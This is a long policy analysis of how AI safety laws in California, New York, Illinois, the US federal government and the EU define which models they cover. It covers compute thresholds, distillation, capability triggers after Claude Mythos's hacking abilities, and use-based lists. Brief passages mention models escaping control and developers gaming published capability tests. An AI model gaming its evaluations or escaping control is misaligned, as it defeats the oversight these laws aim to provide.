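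As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that training cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when it began. The bill did not require the model to be general-purpose, so a weather model above both thresholds would have counted.

The cost condition was probably the stricter of the two. At the price Heim and Koessler use, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would have bought

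(100 / 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations by 2026, so the effective threshold would have risen without any action by legislators. That would have kept smaller companies outside the bill's scope as chips got cheaper. But better algorithms were also making each operation more productive, so the bill would have missed increasingly capable models.

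Under a separate test, the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. That is 30% of the main threshold, close to the one-third rule the European Commission later adopted for modified models. The bill treated smaller modifications as "derivatives" of the original model, and the original developer had to test for the risks they might create. But the definition of a derivative repeated the $10 million floor, probably by mistake. Read literally, it excluded cheap fine-tuning, which is the easiest way to turn a general model into a specialised one.

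An early version of SB 1047 could cover a model based on what it could reasonably be expected to do, as well as by counting operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Legislators dropped the capability test before the bill passed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because of its scope. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

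Newsom's warning was about what might happen later, and he named no dangerous small model. The evidence on biological tools gives the warning some support, though researchers still disagree about how much those tools would help an attacker. His suggested remedy fits the warning poorly, because a law based on sensitive data and critical decisions would cover software for hiring or lending but would be no better than a compute threshold at identifying a hazardous protein model.

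### SB 53

Newsom convened a working group to study the question, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26, dropped the cost condition and added the requirement that a model be a foundation model. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill for leaving out small, specialised models. SB 53 covers them no better, and its foundation model requirement also excludes large specialised models.

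SB 53 lacks SB 1047's protection for employees who report dangers from small models. The earlier bill would have protected employees of a covered developer who reported that any of its models, including one below the threshold, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers from a catastrophic risk, which by definition involves a frontier model.

A defender of SB 53 could answer that its scope matters less because its duties are much lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener gave up: the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the yearly audits, and penalties of up to 30% of the cost of a model's compute. The remaining duties are mostly to publish documents and report incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for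 a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for light duties, but it doesn't help with models outside the definition, whose developers don't have to disclose anything.

Legislators narrowed the bill further in its last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says they did so to address opponents' concerns. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue line for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Developers may still choose to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models, but the provision for these voluntary reports doesn't mention narrow models.

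### The parts of the definition

In the text on Counsel Stack, a foundation model must meet three conditions: a broad data set, "generality of output" and adaptability to many tasks. A model trained only on genomes or traffic footage will usually fail at least one, however much compute its developer used.

The compute threshold then excludes small general models. Since the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a developer can't avoid the law by stopping the main run early. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 3 × 10^25 afterwards has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, so the law covers it.

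SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and retrains it on hazardous biology would therefore probably have no duties under the law unless it used more than 10^26 operations itself. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on such a company at 3 × 10^25 operations.

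The revenue threshold determines which duties a frontier developer has, but it doesn't exempt any model from the law. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of those assessments when they release a model.

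Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but has nothing to sell yet. When it releases the model, it has to publish a short report with its contact details, the release date, the supported languages, and the intended uses and restrictions. The report doesn't have to mention catastrophic risk. If the laboratory keeps the model for its own researchers, it doesn't have to publish this report, but it must still report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about the risks. This is a serious gap, because the public would want to know about a company that puts off selling products to build the most powerful model it can. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about an earlier federal draft, under which such a laboratory would have had no obligations.

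The exclusion of narrow models may also weaken the duties of companies that the law does cover. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from information that is already public in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Legislators were probably thinking of textbooks and websites, but a free protein-design tool also fits that description. If anyone could get similar output from such a tool, a chatbot developer could argue that its own model's output didn't count and leave it out of its risk assessment.

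### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act) in 2025 with a definition much closer to SB 1047's. Under the act, a frontier model was any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. As in SB 1047, the model did not have to be general.

The Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier draft by the New York Legislature had no minimum cost, so it could have covered a student's weekend project. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the main threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, so the Act would only just have covered a distilled model that cost the same.

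The Act defined distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so the clause would not have covered a simple email summariser trained on a large model's answers. It would also have missed a model that had acquired only the larger model's most hazardous skills. The clause required the larger model itself to be above 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore have distilled a large model into a medium one below that threshold, then distilled the medium one into a third, which would have been outside the definition.

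The distillation clause's largest limitation was that a separate part of the Act applied all the duties only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $14 million distilling a competitor's model would have had no duties, even though it had trained a frontier model. In practice the clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own large ones. That would still have been useful, because companies often sell such models to far more people than the originals.

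### The March 2026 amendments

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would soon replace most of it. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened either to replace the whole Act with California's text or to veto it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislators at first rejected because it weakened the Act so much. They won back some provisions in negotiations.

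Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her reason, which was that the original law imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". To address this, the amendments copied California's definitions. They deleted the distillation clause, the $100 million cost condition and the test of developer size based on compute spending. They also removed a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

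The distillation clause probably disappeared because California had nothing like it, not because anyone had concluded that distilled models were safe. Hochul's objection doesn't fit the clause especially well either, because the clause set a minimum cost and defined distillation, which made it more specific than phrases such as "generality of output" in the text that replaced it.

The amendments widened the Act in one respect by removing the cost condition, so it now covers every foundation model above 10^26 operations, even if the training was cheap. If prices keep halving every two years, a training run of that size will cost less than $20 million by 2028, and the original Act would not have covered the resulting model.

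The change from a spending test to a revenue test alters which companies have the full set of duties. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on training and sells nothing would have had every duty under the original Act, but now has only the basic ones. A company with $600 million in sales and a single $80 million training run would have had no duties and now has all of them. Revenue is easier to check, but spending on compute is a better indicator of how powerful a developer's models are likely to be.

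Enforcement is also weaker for companies below the revenue line. The main penalty clause in the New York Legislature's amendments to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it applies only to large frontier developers. The laboratory with no sales would still have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but it could not be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

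### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same foundation-model test, compute threshold and revenue line. Its main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins calls SB 315 the first American law to require such an audit. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's duties, including the company's own published framework, and the company must publish a summary of the findings.

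The audit requirement makes it more expensive for a company to be covered by mistake. A developer that trained an unremarkable chatbot with more than 10^26 operations, and has enough revenue from other products to be covered, would have to pay for an audit every year. But the requirement does nothing about models outside the definition, because an auditor has no reason to examine them.

Using one definition in three states saves developers a lot of legal work, since a company that knows whether the definition covers it in California almost certainly knows the same for the other two. But all three states also miss the same models. If New York had kept its original wording, regulators could at least have compared two approaches.

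### Three invented systems

Three hypothetical models illustrate the effect of the changes: a driving model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on road footage, a genome model trained with 10^24 operations, and a general language model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on the answers of a frontier model, which it nearly equals.

| Invented system | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | Present laws in all three states |
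|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered, too narrow |
| Genome model, 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, too small and too narrow |
| Distilled language model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered, with duties only for a large developer | Not covered, too small |

The present laws handle the driving model best. A faulty software update could conceivably cause many crashes at once, but that wouldn't fit any of the ways the laws list of causing a catastrophe: helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without oversight, and escaping control. SB 1047 would have required the company to write a protocol against dangers its model could hardly pose.

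A video model of the same size would be harder to classify. Its training footage might be very broad, and it could depict almost anything, but it would produce only video. "Generality of output" could mean variety in what the video shows or in the kinds of output the model produces. The definition has no worked examples like the European Commission's, so the developer would have to guess which was meant.

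The genome model falls outside every version of the definition. It would need a hundred times as much compute to reach the threshold, and would also have to pass the foundation-model test. SB 1047 would have let an agency lower the compute figure, but the model would still have been excluded because the bill fixed the cost condition at $100 million, and training the model would cost about $700,000 at the prices used above. The 2023 federal order would have covered the model, because its training compute exceeded the order's threshold.

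The distilled model is the most worrying omission for anyone concerned with general capabilities. The EU would presume that it carries systemic risk because its training compute is above 10^25 operations, but the three state laws do not cover it. Coverage also depends on how the developer made the small model, even though different methods could produce equally capable ones. If a company shrinks its own frontier model by cutting out parts of the network, the result is arguably a modification of the original, so the original's compute counts and the law still applies. If the company instead trains a new, small network on the large model's answers, only the compute for the new training counts.

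### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total AI compute, giving three times as much weight to a forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth as to the 6.3-fold growth of recent years:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

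| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's projection for the higher threshold is similar, at roughly 30 notable models by 2027, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

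Actual counts are harder to find. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. By the middle of that year Epoch AI had counted 33 above 10^25, already within Kumar and Manning's range for December. The most recent published description of models above 10^26, Sexton's from 2026, mentions only a handful. There seems to be no public count for late 2026. A handful would be well below the projected 24, but many companies no longer disclose their training compute, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was too high or the counts are too low.

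The forecast has weaknesses. Kumar and Manning tested it on the years 2020 to 2023, and every true figure fell within their predicted ranges, but they had fitted the forecasting model to data that included those years. Their database of notable models also leaves out many less prominent ones. On the other hand, their totals include image and video models that might fail a test of generality, and models not offered in the United States.

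From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and will publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show how many companies are subject to the strictest duties, but not how many models they have.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They estimate that this would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth. The number stays steady because, in their data, each tenfold range of model size receives about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contains roughly the same number of models. As the largest run grows, a fixed threshold covers more of these ranges, while the moving threshold always covers only the top one.

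Grok 4, the largest model, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, so such a rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 and covered GPT-5, which the states' threshold misses. The rule would be a sensible way to keep a regulator's workload steady, but a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 doesn't become safe because someone trains a larger one in 2028. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. The rule would also miss small specialised models, which would fall even further below the threshold each year.

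### Who can change the definition

Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have set new compute thresholds by regulation every year, with the approval of a nine-member board that included an expert on weapons and someone from the open-source community. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed likely to cause critical harm.

An early draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to California's Attorney General, but legislators removed it. None of the three laws now lets an official change the 10^26 threshold.

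| Law | Who reviews the definition | What they can do | First review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommend changes to the legislature | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Recommend changes; write rules to implement the Act | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency, consulting the Attorney General | Recommend changes to the legislature | 1 January 2029 |

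New York's office has the most discretion. It may adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the Act, and could perhaps use them to explain what counts as a broad data set. It probably could not use a rule to replace 10^26 with another figure, because the Act itself sets that number.

California's Department of Technology does not appear to have published any recommendations yet, and its first report is due in less than a month. It must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Foundation model" is not on the list, although the department could presumably recommend removing those words from the definition of a frontier model. The review is therefore mainly about the compute and revenue thresholds. A lower compute threshold could cover the distilled language model, but the genome model would remain outside the law unless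 legislators also changed the requirement that a model be general.

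## Claude Mythos and rules triggered by what a model can do

A legislature could adopt a capability trigger, a rule that covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever its size or generality. Such a rule would treat a distilled chatbot, a genome model and an enormous general model alike, regardless of how their developers made them. AI companies already had such triggers in their own safety policies when the US government adopted one in 2026, after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking.

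### From a named harm to a consequence

A capability trigger must specify a harm and a level of ability that would make that harm much more likely. It must also specify the tests for that ability, who runs them and judges the results, and what happens to a model that reaches the level. The table compares Anthropic's threshold for weapons, as it appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), with the trigger in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

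| Decision | Anthropic's threshold, May 2025 | US executive order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Level of ability | Significant help to people with basic scientific training | Classified |
| Tests | What attackers could do with the model, compared with online resources from 2023 | Classified benchmarks |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |
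| What follows | Stricter security and safeguards | Developer may give the government access before release |

The level of ability that triggers a rule is the hardest part to define. Every company policy in the Frontier Model Forum's brief uses a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum accepts that developers still have to judge how much help counts as that. Proposals for laws have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI plan, finds the plan far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who should assess them.

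### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos as a general-purpose model that was good at hacking because it was good at coding and reasoning. Mostly without human guidance, Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

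Anthropic gave 11 partner organisations, and more than 40 others that maintain important software, access to Claude Mythos so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. By late May the partners had found over 10,000 severe flaws, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to use it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos's ability to also do this and to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

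No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month, and the security expert Schneier (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it comparable to Mythos at finding flaws. But OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. The release terms were very different because each company made its own decision. Anthropic may also have had other motives. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

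### The order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026, largely in response to Mythos. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

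The order's wording could cover a small model trained solely to find software flaws, if the model did well enough on the tests, because the order has no compute threshold and doesn't require generality. The 2023 order's capability definition, by contrast, applied only to models with tens of billions of parameters. The newer order would still miss a dangerous protein model, because it is only about hacking.

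The framework that officials finished in August is narrower in most respects. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The national security condition could cover biological risks, but the other two conditions exclude most small systems. Open models are outside the framework, and a narrow model may not count as state-of-the-art even if it excels at one dangerous task. The law firm Steptoe had already predicted in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* that narrow-purpose systems were unlikely to be covered.

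In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) notes that excluding open models leaves out the Chinese models that worry US officials most. The exclusion may not help American developers of open models either. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and they don't know whether they could submit their own models.

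A developer can't look up whether its model is covered. The threshold is classified, and officials will share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. A large company can ask its contacts in government, but a start-up with a specialised hacking tool would first have to suspect that its product might qualify, then find the right official.

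The government also acted before its own definition was due. On 12 June, ten days after the order and seven weeks before the deadline, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both conclude that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice, although the two think tanks have very different politics. If they are right, a developer whose model the government covers by mistake could lose weeks of sales.

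### Whether small models can do the same

Security companies soon began testing whether cheaper models could find the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The best-known results are in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. The security firm Vidoc tried two large public models in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, compares several models in *Needles and haystacks*. All three firms benefit if customers believe they don't need Mythos.

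| Test | Models | What the models were given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system | 8 cheap or open models | The relevant function | All 8 found it |
| Fort, the OpenBSD flaw | 8 cheap or open models | The relevant code | 1 explained it fully |
| Fort, the FreeBSD code after repair | 6 models, three attempts each | The repaired function | 1 recognised it as safe every time |
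| Semgrep, the OpenBSD flaw | Large and open models, eight attempts each | The whole file | No fully correct answers |
| Vidoc, five flaws | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | One file at a time, with a coding agent | Both reproduced two, and Claude a third |

The model that explained the OpenBSD flaw was GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI with 5.1 billion active parameters. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a model of that size would need

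10^25 / (6 × 5.1 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens

or 330 trillion, ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. So GPT-OSS-120b is almost certainly far below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold in current law.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear, because Fort gave the models the few lines that mattered, while Mythos had to find them in a vast amount of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the models had hints about what to look for. Semgrep's results support the objection, since models did much better with single functions than with whole files. Fort says the tests don't show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own.

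The models also raised false alarms. In Fort's test of repaired code, the six models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 attempts. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a model that found all 10 but raised false alarms at that rate would also flag about 6,700 safe functions. The real rate would probably be lower, because the repaired code closely resembled the flawed version and the prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. Even so, a person with only the model would have to check many false alarms.

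Software can do much of that checking, which is Fort's main argument. Developers can also train small models specifically for the work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system, built mainly on fine-tuned open models, that found five previously unreported flaws in four software projects. When the researchers replaced the specialised models with general-purpose ones, the system did substantially worse. This is better evidence that a narrow system can be good at one part of hacking. However, three of the five flaws were memory leaks, which are usually minor, and the researchers tested only one broad class of flaw.

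AISI has no product to sell, and it tested whole attacks as well as single skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks and some longer exercises. One of the longer exercises was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the network attack. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the network attack. A full attempt at the attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

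AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. Together, the tests suggest that small models can already do some of the work of finding flaws, especially with good supporting software, but that in mid-2026 large models were still clearly better at planning and completing an attack.

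### Abilities that nobody tests for

If small systems do become dangerous, a capability trigger will cover them only if someone tests them. A trigger based on capability alone is circular for a small developer, because the law applies only if the model has the dangerous ability, but the developer has no reason to test for that ability unless the law already applies. Anthropic found out what Mythos could do because it routinely tests its models for hacking ability. A university group that trains a model to design enzymes will probably measure only how well the enzymes work.

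Developers of security tools are in a better position. They sell the ability to find flaws, so they will know how many their tool finds in customers' software. But they may not know whether a beginner could use it to attack someone else's software, and they can't compare its score with a classified threshold.

A government institute could test models itself, as AISI did. Open models are the easiest to test because anybody can download them, yet the American framework leaves them out. A small closed tool is harder to test, and officials would first have to know it exists. The institute would also need a way to choose which specialised models to test, since there are far too many to test all of them.

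The American trigger applies to an "AI model", so it has the same gap as other definitions that consider one model at a time. If Fort is right that much of the ability comes from the surrounding system, a test of the model alone could miss that ability.

### Precaution when tests are inconclusive

A developer that tests its model may still not get a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections that its policy required for models above its weapons threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was above the threshold, as it had for earlier models, but it had not established that it was. The protections included filters to block help with weapons and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, and the model stayed on sale.

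Simple statistics help explain why ruling out an ability is so hard. If a model fails n independent tests and never succeeds, its true success rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 failures, the rate could be 10%. A developer would need about 300 to bring that down to 1%, and studies in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks are far too expensive to repeat that often. The tests may also be easier or harder than the real thing.

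Precaution makes over-inclusion more likely by design. Suppose a company can't rule out a dangerous ability in ten models, and only one has it. If the company protects all ten, it burdens nine unnecessarily, but if it waits for proof, it may release the dangerous one unprotected. When the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, protecting all ten seems better, provided the protections are as light as they were for Claude Opus 4.

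The same rule could be unfair to small developers if a legislature adopted it. Anthropic's tests were inconclusive even though it had spent heavily on them, and an academic group might fail to rule out a danger because it couldn't afford the tests. A law that presumed danger until a developer disproved it would therefore cover thousands of harmless biological tools. A regulator could avoid this by requiring some sign of danger before the presumption applied, such as training on data about dangerous viruses.

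### Security tools that pass a test for attackers

Tests for hacking ability can also cover systems built for defence. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, but in order to repair them. A tool that finds flaws well will therefore score highly in a test of offensive ability, whatever its developer intended.

Tools of this kind already exist. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that a range of security tools rivalled Mythos at finding and exploiting critical flaws. AISLE's tool had found six of 18 flaws recently disclosed in Curl, a widely used open-source program. AISLE says that academics in Berkeley rank it first in three of eight categories for discovering flaws, ahead of every leading AI company. The company is promoting itself, but the claim could also be read as an admission that its system has advanced cyber capabilities.

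A better test would focus on whether a model can build complete attacks. Anthropic worried most about this ability, and Fort says that defenders need it much less often than they need to find, sort and repair flaws. The test wouldn't separate attack from defense perfectly, because defenders sometimes have to show that a flaw is real, which takes them part of the way to an attack. But it would still exclude many tools that only scan code.

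Risk also depends on who can use a tool. A company that scans only its own customers' software poses much less risk than one that sells the same tool to anyone. Anthropic accounts for this in its own rules. Since October 2026, security professionals who qualify have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks.

### Biological tests for beginners

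For biology, the leading companies mostly use a type of threshold that the Frontier Model Forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it if it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help in making or using a biological weapon than they could get elsewhere. In May 2025, the companies' definitions differed on who receives the help and what they compare it with.

| Company | Who receives the help | Compared with |
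|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic scientific or technical training | Online resources from 2023 |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |

The basis for comparison can change the result. For example, 5% of beginners might be able to complete a difficult exercise with the resources of 2023, 20% with today's free tools, and 25% with a new model. The new model multiplies their chances by five compared with 2023, the baseline Anthropic uses, but by only 1.25 compared with today's tools, the baseline Amazon uses. Under a rule like Amazon's, each new model could look harmless because the previous one was already dangerous. Comparing with a fixed year avoids this, but the Forum thinks it may become too inflexible as other risks change.

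Testing beginners makes sense for a chatbot, which can explain a procedure and answer questions when something goes wrong. It makes much less sense for a protein-design model such as ESM3, which is a tool for experts. A beginner would hardly know what to type, so the test could measure almost no uplift even though a trained biologist might gain a great deal from the model.

Some companies have thresholds for experts too. Microsoft's "medium" level covers a model that gives someone with a doctorate some help in developing a known threat, and OpenAI's "critical" level includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. A protein model could meet these descriptions. But a low threshold for helping experts would be very broad, since almost any good laboratory tool makes a biologist more productive. A threshold limited to new and highly dangerous threats would be hard to test safely.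 These policies also bind only the companies that wrote them, not the universities that build most biological models.

Because an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

### The case for capability triggers

Despite these faults, the Frontier Model Forum considers capability a better indicator of risk than compute, and easier to measure than risk itself. The events of 2026 support this. Anthropic and the government reacted to Mythos because it could break into software, an ability they could not have discovered by counting operations.

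A capability trigger can also lead to a more suitable response. A developer that knows its model is dangerous at hacking can restrict that ability and leave its other uses open, which it couldn't do if it knew only that training took more than 10^26 operations. The restrictions can also end if better safeguards make the model safe to release or defenders repair most of the flaws it can find, whereas a model's training compute never falls.

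Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics' argument that Mythos was a false alarm, because GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of hacking benchmarks and caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a threshold is meant to identify models that could cause serious harm, and most such models may never do so. OpenAI also had safeguards on GPT-5.5, and defenders were repairing flaws at the time.

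It matters a lot whether outsiders can check the tests. Fort tested the models on the repaired code only after a reader objected that one of them still reported a flaw in it, and then published results that made most of the models look worse. Nobody outside government can correct the NSA's benchmarks this way. Officials have a reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could game a published test and attackers might learn from it. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the level of ability that worries them and the kinds of system they test, so that a small developer would at least know when to ask about its own system.

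## Categories based on use: the EU high-risk list and New York City's hiring law

Use-based categories require neither counting operations nor testing for dangerous abilities, because they cover any system that does a listed job, whatever its size. Suppose an employer has a program that scores applicants with 50 adjustable numbers, which it learned by going through 100,000 past applications 100 times. By the formula for language models, which is only a rough guide for such a simple program, the training took

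6 × 50 × (100,000 × 100) = 3 × 10^9 FLOP

An Nvidia A100 could perform that many operations in about ten millionths of a second. No compute threshold could sensibly cover this program, but the program could unfairly turn away thousands of people.

Use-based rules mostly deal with different harms from frontier laws. The Center for Data Innovation places discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data in a separate layer of law, whose rules "attach to how people use a system, rather than how they build it". Use-based rules are still the main way existing law covers small and narrow systems. How well they cover these systems depends on how legislators word each use and who decides whether a system fits the wording.

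### The EU's high-risk list

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk based on their use, separately from general-purpose models with systemic risk. Annex III lists particular uses, such as filtering job applications or judging creditworthiness, under eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Lawyers call these stand-alone systems, as in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, to distinguish them from AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, which is classified as high-risk under a different provision.

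Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For most of the list, it assesses its own compliance. Only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer.

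Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states. The purpose is clear for a product that sorts CVs but much less clear for a chatbot, because an employer can paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties, so this employer could become responsible for a system it didn't build. The amended article requires the original developer to help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer could therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and the employer would have to meet the provider's obligations without that information.

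### Minor tasks and profiling

The list would cover many trivial tools if read literally, so Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Invented example from hiring |
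|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting CVs to one file format |
| Improving the result of work a person has already done | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview report |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone reviews it properly | Showing that one office has begun to reject far more applicants than before |
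| Preparing for an assessment | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

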